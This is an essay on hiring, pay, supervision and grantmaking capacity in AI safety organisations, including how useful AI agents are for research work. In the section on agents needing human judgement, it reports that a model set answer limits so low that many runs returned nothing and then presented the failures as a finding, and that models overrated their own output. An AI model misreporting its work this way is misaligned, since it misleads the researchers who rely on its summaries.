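An employer whose hires always succeed is probably too cautious. By the earlier calculation, a director whose staff's time is worth $400 an hour should start a search if the chance of success is above 52%, so he should expect some hires to fail. Even if ten hires each had an 80% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about one time in nine.

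Delay is another sign. If the junior researcher would produce her $272,222 of value evenly over two years, each month without her costs about $11,300. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. An employer with a process like that should review its last few hiring rounds and drop any stage that hasn't changed a decision. It should also worry if its favourite candidates keep accepting other offers before it decides, or if people it rejected are doing well in similar jobs elsewhere. It's easy to check how rejected candidates are doing if they stay in the field, but abrahamrowe has rarely seen an organisation do it.

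Nick thought that organisations facing urgent problems should hire as many technology companies did during the pandemic, expanding quickly and training people who weren't a perfect fit. Many of those companies then laid off large numbers of staff in 2022 and 2023. A small nonprofit would find such layoffs harder to survive, and its employees may have moved to another country to join it. When someone has left a job to join GiveWell, it feels obliged to look for a way to make the new job work, and to give plenty of notice if it can't.

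An organization has probably hired too fast if new staff are waiting for work. GiveWell sometimes held off hiring because it had no work to assign that mattered, that a beginner could do and that a manager could judge. Before advertising a job, a director can check whether he has such work by writing down the new hire's first three assignments and what a good result would look like for each. If he can't, he should do some of the work himself first. After the new hire starts, the director should compare the hours of supervision with his estimate. If he allowed four a week and she still needs eight after six months, he shouldn't begin another search until he knows why.

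## Setting pay

The value of a new hire's work sets an upper limit on the salary a director will offer, but directors usually pay far less.

Suppose the researcher in the earlier examples earns $200,000 a year and does work worth $1 million to the nonprofit. Her next best job would pay $250,000, but she would accept $70,000 less to work on safety, so she will stay for anything above $180,000. Any salary between $180,000 and $1 million leaves both her and the nonprofit better off than if she left. But the nonprofit can't spend the money it pays her above $180,000 on computing or another salary, so the director needs a reason to pay it. The higher value of her work isn't a reason, because he gets that work at any salary above $180,000.

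A better reason is that he doesn't know the lowest salary she would accept and will lose her if he guesses too low. By the earlier calculation, finding and supervising even a new junior researcher costs $140,800 in senior staff time, so a $10,000 raise pays for itself if it lowers the chance that she leaves this year by about seven percentage points.

### Pay in 2026

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job advertisement from March, lists pay of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for alignment research in San Francisco. The pay range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) is £250,000 to £270,000. Anthropic's employees also own shares in the company.

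Nonprofits pay less, though funders pay better than most of the groups they fund. According to *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, senior programme officers at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, earn $250,000 to $400,000.

| Job | Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher or engineer, San Francisco | Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| Alignment researcher or engineer, London | Anthropic | £250,000–£270,000, plus shares |
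| Senior programme officer | Open Philanthropy | $250,000–$400,000 |
| Senior designer, Berkeley | Lightcone | $160,000–$300,000 |
| Campus manager, Berkeley | Lightcone | $100,000–$300,000 |
| Hiring associate, Washington | GovAI | $120,000–$136,000 |
| Hiring associate, London | GovAI | £74,000–£85,000 |

The table compares different jobs, so it overstates what a given person would lose by choosing a nonprofit. Even at Anthropic, a hiring associate would earn less than an alignment researcher. Lightcone's own estimate is a better guide for its staff, since Lightcone aims to pay each person about 70% of what they could earn in industry.

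### The bidding since 2025

In mid-2025, Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta, according to Fortune (2025). Dario Amodei refused to respond to such offers individually, because he thought doing so would be unfair to other staff and damage Anthropic's culture.

Advertised salaries for safety research have changed much less than these sums suggest. An older Anthropic advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* gave a range of $280,000 to $600,000. The bottom of the range has since risen by a quarter, and the top has fallen.

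The gap has widened mainly because of shares. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees who weren't founders were each worth at least $100 million. New recruits shouldn't expect similar gains, because early employees got their shares when the company was worth a small fraction of its present $1.35 trillion. For a new grant to grow tenfold, Anthropic would have to be worth $13.5 trillion.

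The listing could make some of the company's employees harder for a nonprofit to hire and others easier. Those who would forfeit shares if they left have more reason to stay. But someone who already owns $40 million of shares and can sell them doesn't need a salary, so she may be easier to hire than a colleague who joined last month.

AI companies also compete for people outside engineering. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the first half of the year. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics runs from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim thinks access to the companies' inner workings may tempt these people even more than the money. Money also isn't enough to keep everyone.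 Axios reports that several researchers whom Meta recruited at great expense soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

### The case for paying near the market rate

In 2021, Lightcone announced that it would pay industry salaries minus 30%. It expected salaries to start at $150,000 and was willing to pay $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere. This was generous for a nonprofit, but several readers of the announcement thought it should pay more. Effective altruism seemed to have more money than it could spend, and they couldn't see why an organisation that believed the future of humanity was at stake would try to save 30% on staff. One engineer argued that a group in a hurry shouldn't spend an extra month looking for someone, or settle for someone worse, to save on salaries.

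The argument is strong for senior posts, but the nonprofit keeps paying the higher salary after the search ends. Suppose a senior candidate could earn $300,000 in industry, so that Lightcone's rule gives her $210,000. Paying her the full market rate would cost an extra $7,500 a month, or $180,000 over two years. In the 2024 survey, leaders valued filling a senior post at $1.45 million on average. If that figure covers two years of work and is net of the lower salary, the nonprofit loses about $60,000 in value for each month the post is empty. The higher offer therefore has to shorten the search by three months to be worthwhile, unless it also attracts someone better.

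For the junior post in the earlier example, a month's delay costs only about $11,300. If the market rate is $150,000, removing the 30% discount costs $90,000 over two years, so the higher offer would have to prevent about eight months of delay to break even.

The calculation gets much worse if existing staff expect the same raise. Raising ten people from $210,000 to $300,000 costs $1.8 million over two years, as much as a delay of two and a half years in filling the senior post. Some of that money might keep people who would otherwise have left, but the director can no longer justify the expense by pointing to one vacancy.

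Lightcone partly avoids this problem by basing each salary on what that person could earn elsewhere. It has used people's previous pay, job offers or estimates from outsiders who know the industry. The drawback is that two people who do the same work equally well can earn very different amounts because one of them used to work at Google. One engineer pointed out that a candidate who has to collect other offers to show what she could earn may decide to take one. Lightcone's head didn't mind, and had encouraged earlier recruits to look seriously at other jobs so that both sides could be confident they were making the right choice.

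The 70% rule still holds for most jobs at Lightcone. *Hiring*, Lightcone's earlier advertisement for someone to run its campus, added a minimum salary of $120,000. Lightcone now also has a maximum of around $300,000 to $400,000, because it can't pay 70% of the salaries above $5 million that some people in AI earn. With a maximum of $350,000, the rule no longer works for anyone who could earn more than $500,000 elsewhere, which includes the researchers AI companies want most. Someone with a $5 million offer would get 7% of it.

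Lightcone's experience also shows why it may be wise to start salaries a little low. A few years after readers urged it to pay more, it was struggling to raise enough money to survive, and a reader asked whether it had considered halving salaries. An employer can raise pay when a search fails, but people who have signed a lease or taken out a mortgage based on their present salary can't easily accept a cut.

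### What high pay does to the pool of applicants

Others in effective altruism want pay to be moderate even when there is money for more. They worry that high salaries attract people who care less about the cause, and that these people will choose research questions because the questions interest them, or hire others like themselves. One advocate had seen two people who didn't share a group's values disrupt the work of ten others and nearly drive out some of the best. He didn't want anyone to struggle financially, and suggested paying up to 80% of the market rate, with a lower percentage for people who could earn more elsewhere. Someone who could earn $200,000 might get 60%, or $120,000.

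Whether higher pay does this kind of damage depends on how well the employer can tell which applicants care about the aim. Suppose a moderate salary attracts 40 able applicants, 30 of whom care, and a high salary attracts 200, 50 of whom care. If interviews judge 80% of each group correctly, 92% of those who pass at the moderate salary will care about the aim, but only 57% at the high one. If interviews are right 95% of the time, the figure at the high salary rises to 86%, and the larger pool is probably worth having for the 20 extra applicants who care.

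Offering a low salary is one way to test whether applicants share an organisation's aims, but perhaps a poor one. A researcher who had surveyed the general public objected that people who are willing to give things up for others don't necessarily care about doing so effectively. The correlation between the two in his data was only about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone who is more generous than average has about a 58% chance of also caring more than average about effectiveness, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. A critic replied that the survey's scales weren't good enough to settle the matter, and job applicants may differ from the public. But many people accept low pay at charities unconnected to effective altruism, so accepting it can't show much about whether someone shares a particular organisation's aims.

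Paying people less the more committed they are also gives applicants a reason to appear less committed. An employer can avoid this by paying everyone the same or by basing pay only on outside offers.

Amodei is the most prominent person said to worry about motives, though the claim comes from a single unnamed source. Anthropic's interviews suggest that the company takes motives seriously. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that one applicant had to say how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote online that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate pay, so applicants gain nothing by bargaining hard.

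Candidates can easily answer such a question dishonestly, especially if they have paid thousands of dollars for interview coaching, as some have. Anthropic has also created much of the problem itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that people online quickly pointed out that Anthropic paid the most, even though its chief executive worried about recruits coming for the money.

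None of this shows that recruits who come for the money do worse work. A company whose shares have made hundreds of people very rich is also not much of a guide for a nonprofit choosing between salaries of $150,000 and $200,000, because an applicant interested only in money could earn more elsewhere in either case.

### Whether a pay cut is a donation

On one view, a pay cut taken to work in AI safety is a donation, and it saves the field nothing. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 at a technology company and would accept $100,000 from a safety nonprofit. The nonprofit pays $100,000 less than the market rate, but if she can live on $100,000, she could have kept her old job and donated the other $100,000 to AI safety. When she changes jobs, the field pays her $100,000 and loses the $100,000 she could have donated, so her work costs it $200,000. Hiring an equally good engineer who insists on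 full pay and donates nothing would cost the same.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that she would have donated everything she was prepared to give up, which hardly anyone does. In return for the pay cut, she gets work she believes in and colleagues who share her concerns. She might gladly give up $100,000 for these, but not be willing to keep writing advertising software and donate half her salary. Suppose that, like many effective altruists, she gives away 10% of whatever she earns. She would have donated $20,000 from her old job and will donate $10,000 from the new one. The field loses at most $10,000 in donations, so the pay cut still saves it at least $90,000 overall.

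The nonprofit can't pay $200,000 and count on committed staff to give back what they don't need. If ten people each get an extra $100,000 and three of them return it all, the nonprofit is $700,000 worse off. Even those three may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. Tax also takes a share, because salaries are usually subject to payroll taxes even if the employee gives the money away, and not every country offers a deduction for gifts to a foreign charity. People are also less likely to give back money they have already received than to accept a lower salary to begin with. One effective altruist compared this to organ donation, where far more people take part if they have to opt out than if they have to opt in.

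The argument is more useful for comparing charities. Suppose a charity spends $400,000 a year and its two founders each take $35,000, although replacing either of them would cost $90,000 a year. The same work would cost $510,000 at market rates, so the charity looks about 28% more cost-effective than it would if it paid its founders market salaries. A donor who compares it with a rival that does pay market salaries may choose the wrong one, and the rival comes under pressure to cut pay. Evaluators could avoid this by using market salaries in their calculations and listing the difference as a gift from the founders.

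Donors may not welcome the change. One said he was inspired by a fund manager who took no salary, and not at all by hearing that a senior manager at an effective altruist organisation earned $227,461. He didn't claim this was the right way to choose a charity, but an organisation that depends on such donors has to take their reactions into account.

### Paying experienced people in mid-career

Pay cuts cause the most trouble when an organisation wants to hire someone with 10 or 15 years' experience. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which draws on interviews with senior people who check that AI systems are safe, argues that most of them will take a pay cut of up to about half for work they believe in, but will turn the job down if the cut is larger. A neurosurgeon who can earn $1 million can refuse $200,000 without being greedy.

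The most able people face the largest cuts, because bonuses and shares often make up more than half of their pay and nonprofits rarely offer either. If a nonprofit pays 70% of previous salary, an engineer who earned $200,000 in salary and nothing else would take a 30% cut. An engineer who earned $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares would go from $1 million to $280,000, a 72% cut.

Experienced people also need to know that the job will last. A six-month grant may suit a recent graduate, but someone with children and a mortgage can't sensibly leave a secure post for it. The article recommends having at least two years of funding before trying to hire experienced people, with reviews after 6 and 12 months so funders can catch a project that is going wrong. It also recommends giving these hires a real step up in responsibility, since future employers will judge them by it.

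An organisation that can't offer shares can ask its funders for money to pay higher salaries. Or it can set itself up as a public benefit company, which is a business with a stated social purpose, and let staff own part of it. American charities must keep pay "reasonable" or risk losing their tax status, but they can pay near the top of the market if they document what comparable employers pay.

The evidence for a limit of about half is weak. It comes from one person's impressions and from pay data showing that someone who moves from a well-paid job at a large company to an ordinary one at a small company typically loses about that much anyway. The comparison with funders is more convincing. If a foundation has to pay its own senior staff $300,000 to get good people, it should expect the groups it funds to have the same difficulty.

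### Signs that pay is too low or too high

One organisation in effective altruism tried to set salaries so that pay was neither a major reason to work there nor a reason not to. An employer can check whether this has worked by asking people who turned down an offer, or resigned, what they did instead and what would have changed their minds.

Pay is probably too low if searches fail because the preferred candidates withdraw once they hear the salary, or if people leave when they have a child or want to buy a home. A staff made up almost entirely of people in their twenties or people with family money also suggests low pay, because those who couldn't afford to take the job may never have applied. But people also leave for reasons other than pay. A researcher who joins an AI company's safety team may have wanted its computing power, in which case a raise wouldn't have kept her.

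It is harder to tell when pay is too high than when it is too low, because nobody complains. One sign is that finalists can't explain why the organisation's problem matters or what they would work on if they had the choice. Another is that employees who no longer believe in the work stay because they couldn't earn as much elsewhere. Candidates' questions about salary are not evidence of overpayment, since anyone with bills to pay should ask them.

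A director can also compare hiring rounds before and after a raise. If he increases the salary from $150,000 to $200,000 and applications rise from 100 to 300, but he would still be happy to hire only the same five people, the raise has added about 17 hours of reading, at five minutes per application, without giving him anyone else he wants to hire.

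## Dividing experienced people's time between their own work, supervision and AI tools

A raise may keep a senior researcher at a nonprofit, but it doesn't lengthen her week. To decide how she should spend it, her director can treat the week as a budget. A made-up one for 40 hours might look like this:

| Use | Hours | What it yields | How soon | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own research | 16 | Results, and a reputation that attracts juniors | Months | Very few people |
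| Supervising two juniors | 8 | Better work from them, and perhaps another senior person | Weeks for the work, years for the person | Other seniors, or a research manager for part of it |
| Management and hiring | 10 | A team that works well | Weeks or months | An operations lead, for much of it |
| Outside requests | 6 | Help for other people in the field | Varies | Often many people |

The senior researcher will have to divide her time between her own work, supervision and AI tools, so the director should ask what the last hour spent on each produces. Suppose a junior's time is worth $60 an hour, or $2,400 a week, and that without guidance he wastes half of every second week, which costs $600 a week on average. A weekly one-hour meeting that prevents this waste is worth more than an hour of her research, which is worth $400. If a second hour would prevent only another $200 of waste, she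 should hold it only if he also learns something worth at least $200.

Outside requests are easy to misjudge because each one is small and the person asking doesn't pay for the researcher's time. At six hours a week, they take up 288 hours over a 48-week year, worth $115,200 at $400 an hour. Some of that time is well spent. A government office may have nobody else to ask whether a safety test makes sense, but ten other people could probably review the paper a journal has just sent her.

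### What supervision costs and what it buys

The value of supervision is harder to estimate because most of it may come years later. Suppose a field has 100 senior people, and each spends 20% of her time for a year supervising two juniors, or about four hours a week on each. This takes 20 years of full-time senior work in total. If a quarter of the 200 juniors can supervise others after three years, the field has gained 50 new senior people, using less than five months of senior time for each.

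That estimate is based on the juniors needing a senior's attention only in the first year and learning on the job for the next two. If they need it for all three years, the total is 60 senior-years. The table shows when the juniors' work makes up for the time spent on them, and how far ahead or behind the field is after five and ten years.

| Case | New senior people | Senior-years spent | Breaks even after | Net gain by year 5 | Net gain by year 10 |
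|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of supervision | 50 | 20 | 3.4 years | 80 | 330 |
| Three years of supervision | 50 | 60 | 4.2 years | 40 | 290 |
| Three years, and half the new seniors leave the field | 25 | 60 | 5.4 years | −10 | 115 |
| Three years, and only one junior in ten becomes senior | 20 | 60 | 6 years | −20 | 80 |

If the important decisions about AI come within three years, the field loses in all four cases, not counting whatever the juniors produce while they are learning. If the field has ten years, it gains more than it gives up even in the worst case. Some of the juniors would have become senior anyway, perhaps after a doctorate or an engineering job where somebody else supervised them. If that is true of half of the 50, the result is the same as if half had left.

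The quality of supervision matters as much as the time spent on it. A director who wants faster growth might give each senior person four juniors instead of two without giving her more time to supervise them, so that each junior gets two hours a week. This produces more senior people only if more than 12.5% of the juniors reach that level. If the rate falls to 10%, the field gets 40 new seniors instead of 50, and 360 people fall short instead of 150.

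All these rates are invented. Training programmes could replace them with real ones by checking how many of their fellows supervise anyone three years after finishing.

### Whether to train people first or do the research first

The table treats a year of work now as equal to a year later. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this assumption in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His first point, which favours waiting, is that someone working on a distant danger is "nearsighted" and may pick the wrong danger, focus on the wrong part of it, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

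Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from finding out sooner. A skill learned early is useful for longer. Work that brings in more workers can compound, and Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours later. The supervision example gives a similar result under its most favourable assumptions, where one year of a senior person's time adds 2.5 new people, who will work for 50 years in total if each stays for 20. Ord also mentioned research that has to go through many stages in order, which adding people can't speed up much, but he was least sure how early it needs to start.

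He concluded that people should concentrate on finding the right direction, improving their skills and growing the movement over the next decade, and do more of the specific research after that. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and that decade ended in 2024. By his own schedule, senior people should already be moving some of their time from training others to research. Researchers can also foresee better than they could then which work will be useful, because they can test their ideas on powerful AI systems that now exist.

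One reader of the essay doubted that a field could grow first and do research later, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Ord had partly granted this, since he thought some early research was needed to win academic credibility and keep a movement going. A senior researcher who gives up her own work to supervise full time may therefore have less to teach after a few years and attract weaker juniors.

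Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work with that in mind. In the supervision example, three years of supervision loses 60 senior-years if everything important happens by year three, and gains 290 if the field has ten years. If these are the only two possibilities, supervision is worthwhile unless the chance of the short one is above 83%. But a year of research may be worth much more when time is short and few people are working on the problem. If it is worth five times as much, the threshold falls to about 49%.

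A field that is unsure whether research or supervision is the better use of experienced people's time should do both, but not every person has to. An excellent researcher who mentors poorly should spend less than 20% of their time supervising, and a colleague who mentors well should spend more.

### People who can free senior time

Employers told MATS that they were shortest of supervision, but senior researchers don't have to provide all of it. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes several jobs that exist largely to save leaders' time. A research manager sets goals with researchers, keeps projects on schedule and reviews papers, but doesn't need to understand the research as deeply as the people doing it. A chief of staff takes over part of an executive's work, such as a hiring round or public communications. A chief operating officer builds the systems for hiring,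 pay and management, and a recruiting lead runs the search for candidates.

Two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. One expert said good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people wanted the job. One chief of staff thought their work had helped mainly by letting the chief executive concentrate on more urgent strategic questions. These accounts are good evidence that employers want such people, but weaker evidence of how much time they save, because a post that is hard to fill may not save anyone many hours.

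A director can estimate how much senior time a research manager would save. Suppose she costs $150,000 a year and looks after ten juniors, each of whom now takes four hours of a senior's time a week. If she takes over two of those hours for each junior and needs two hours a week of senior time herself, she frees 18 hours a week. Over a 48-week year that is 864 hours at about $174 each, which is a good price if a senior's time is worth $400 an hour. But if the seniors don't trust her judgement and hand over only half an hour per junior, she frees just 144 hours a year, at more than $1,000 each.

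Trust takes longest to build in the jobs closest to an organisation's leaders. A chief of staff has to learn how the executive would handle situations, so employers want people who already know the field. According to 80,000 Hours, many organisations find it easier to promote their own junior staff than to hire an experienced manager who lacks context. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Junior operations staff can also "eat their boss's job", as one chief executive put it, by growing into the work.

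Shared teaching materials can reduce mentoring time without adding a yearly salary. A commenter on *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?* listed senior researchers' mentoring time as one bottleneck, and exercises, textbooks and seminars as ways to use less of it. If a senior researcher spends 60 hours writing exercises that save her three hours of explanation per junior, she recovers that time after twenty juniors. She might take ten years to supervise that many alone, but a training programme could have twenty in one intake. Exercises work best for things that every junior has to learn, and don't replace feedback on whether a particular junior's project is worth continuing.

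Delegation often takes more time than it saves when the task is rare or mistakes are hard to spot. Suppose a monthly report takes the researcher three hours. She spends six hours teaching an assistant to write it and then an hour checking each one, so she saves two hours a month and recovers the training time after three months. If she has to rewrite half of the reports from scratch, she saves only half an hour a month on average and needs a year to recover that time, by which point the funder may want a different report.

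### Which hours AI agents replace

The same calculation applies to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance. They don't need a salary or three years of training, but somebody still has to explain the task and check the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from an estimated 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports rates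 of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours, and she needs 15 minutes to explain it to an agent and 30 to check the result. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. Using the agent saves her time on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time, because explaining and checking take 45 minutes, a quarter of the three hours.

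| Agent's success rate | Her average time, if checking takes 30 minutes | If checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 46% | 2 hours 22 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 79% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |

At OpenAI's average rate, the agent saves her 38 minutes if the work is easy to check and takes 22 more minutes of her time if it isn't. This calculation slightly overstates the time lost to failures, since a failed attempt may need only a small correction. But it also assumes she catches every failure, which makes agents look more useful than they are. TechRadar notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. OpenAI's rates also cover only the tasks its researchers chose to give to agents, and the mix may have changed as the agents improved.

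Agents can be expensive too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. Over 240 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $576,000, more than the salary Anthropic advertises for an alignment researcher in San Francisco. OpenAI runs its own models, so list prices are a poor guide to its actual costs. A nonprofit that pays list prices and values a researcher's time at $400 an hour would need the equivalent of six more hours of her work a day to justify spending as much.

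OpenAI's staff value coding agents highly. When the company asked what they would trade to keep the best ones for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 101 people took part. Nobody had to give up any colleagues, so these answers have the same weakness as the $3 million that leaders wanted for a senior hire. Respondents may also have pictured losing the 40% of colleagues they would miss least.

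### Where agents still need a person's judgement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models met 65% of those standards (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

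Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a senior researcher who read only the summary could have believed it.

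Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), published by Epoch in November, gives results for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so researchers can't yet leave it to one agent to check another's work.

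A Princeton-led team found similar problems in longer projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team gave agents six days to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of two and one out of six. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they dropped promising ideas after weak tests and kept going with poor ones. When they found problems while reviewing their own work, they mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the agents used older models than those in Epoch's November test.

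### Whether AI makes senior people scarcer

Some people conclude that AI makes good judgement scarcer and junior staff less necessary. That can be true even if AI also relieves the shortage, as others expect, by helping each experienced person get more done.

Suppose a project needs ten hours of a senior researcher's judgement and 90 hours of junior work. With three juniors, who work 120 hours a week between them, the team can complete one and a third projects a week, which takes about 13 hours of the senior researcher's time. A fourth junior would let the team complete more. Now suppose AI cuts the junior work from 90 hours to 30. The same team could complete four projects a week, but these would take 40 hours of the senior researcher's time, which is her whole week. Tripling the team's output makes the shortage of finished research less severe. But a fourth junior would now add nothing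 unless someone senior also had more time, because each further project needs another ten hours of senior judgement.

At OpenAI, agents have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that researchers were asking fewer questions in an internal help channel, and that one team had closed its staffed support sessions. This saves time for experienced people, who would otherwise have answered many of those questions. But high-level planning remained a rare use of agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind their part of its latest models.

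The company hasn't needed fewer people for safety work so far. Between January and September, while its use of agents was growing rapidly, the working time it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% through new hires and transfers. Part of the increase followed a security incident in July, so it doesn't show that agents create demand for safety researchers, but it is some evidence that agents haven't already replaced them.

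AI can also use up senior time. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% of whom had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to redo. A junior who can write one bad report a day on his own can send his supervisor five with an AI agent. If each takes her 40 minutes to read, she loses more than three hours that day.

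It is much less certain how long judgement will stay scarce. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher in November than the best models had in Epoch's October report, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One OpenAI researcher thought people were still better at choosing ideas but wasn't at all sure this would last. In the supervision example, a junior who starts training now will be ready to supervise others at the end of 2029. If AI can choose research directions well by then, the gains in the table will be much smaller, at least for research.

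That is a reason to make supervision useful sooner, but not to stop it, since the forecasts could easily be wrong. For example, juniors can check AI agents' work before a senior person sees it. At first she should also read everything herself and count the mistakes they miss. If a junior finds eight of 20 mistakes in his first month and 18 of 20 in his sixth, she can start reading only a sample. She also has direct evidence of his judgement, which she could share with his next employer.

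## Whether AI safety has too few grantmakers for its money

An AI agent can run a researcher's experiments, but funders still rely on a small number of people to decide which projects to fund. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving posted a job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, to ease a shortage of staff time that was holding back its grants.

### What grantmakers do

A grantmaker's most familiar task is to judge proposals. She works out whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicants can do it, then recommends a decision to someone more senior. She can also change the proposal, for example by suggesting a bigger budget or making the second half of the money depend on early results.

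*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) describes a grant from Mendel's first year in the job. A researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should, and they say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

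Grantmakers also create projects that nobody has proposed, which they call active grantmaking. They decide what the field is missing, write a plan, look for a founder and help that person get started. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI governance team at Coefficient Giving and whose forum name is lukeprog, gives the example of a credible scorecard comparing AI companies. He says this work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewing old grants.

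Grantmakers also do work that has little to do with particular grants. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 after two and a half years, guessed that he had spent a third of his time on other things, such as advising organisations, writing strategy memos and introducing people to each other. A colleague who did the same would have about 1,330 hours a year left for grants. If she moved $10 million a year, roughly the average at Coefficient Giving, she could spend 133 hours on each million. Some new grantmakers move more than $50 million in their first year. At that rate they would have less than 27 hours per million, so they are very unlikely to be using most of the money to create organisations from scratch.

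### How many grantmakers there are

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs were counted. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million each.

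The main grantmaking teams have grown, but more slowly than the money. By Hazell's rough count from old staff pages, Coefficient Giving's programme staff for AI and biosecurity doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. Mendel reports that the funder's technical safety team tripled in a year, to three grant investigators, while the team's grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million.

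The team thought the additional grants were about as good as the earlier ones. This is the best evidence that a lack of staff was holding back spending, because the additional grants should have been worse if the team had been running out of good projects. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of the projects had not had time to produce results.

### How much Anthropic money has arrived

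Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 set a market price for the shares its staff had promised to charity, but it has not yet led to many of those donations. The clearest evidence of actual giving predates the listing. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that employees gave shares to charity in August and that the company recorded a $2 billion expense to match them. Anthropic matches newer employees' gifts one for one and longer-serving employees' gifts three for one, so staff must have given between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion.

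| Source | Rough value | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff gifts in August, with the company's match | $2.7–4 billion | Staff have given the shares, and the company has matched them |
| Other staff pledges | $23 billion | Staff have promised the shares |
| The company's match for those pledges | $53 billion | The company has reserved shares and pays when staff give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The fund has committed $200 million |
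| The seven founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders have promised 80% of their shares |

The August gifts may overlap with the pledges, so the rows don't add up to a reliable total. The three middle figures come from a TechCrunch estimate, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, that assumed a share price of about $95. The shares have since fallen below their listing price of $83, which lowers the $156 billion to at most $136 billion. The founders' pledges are also voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes.

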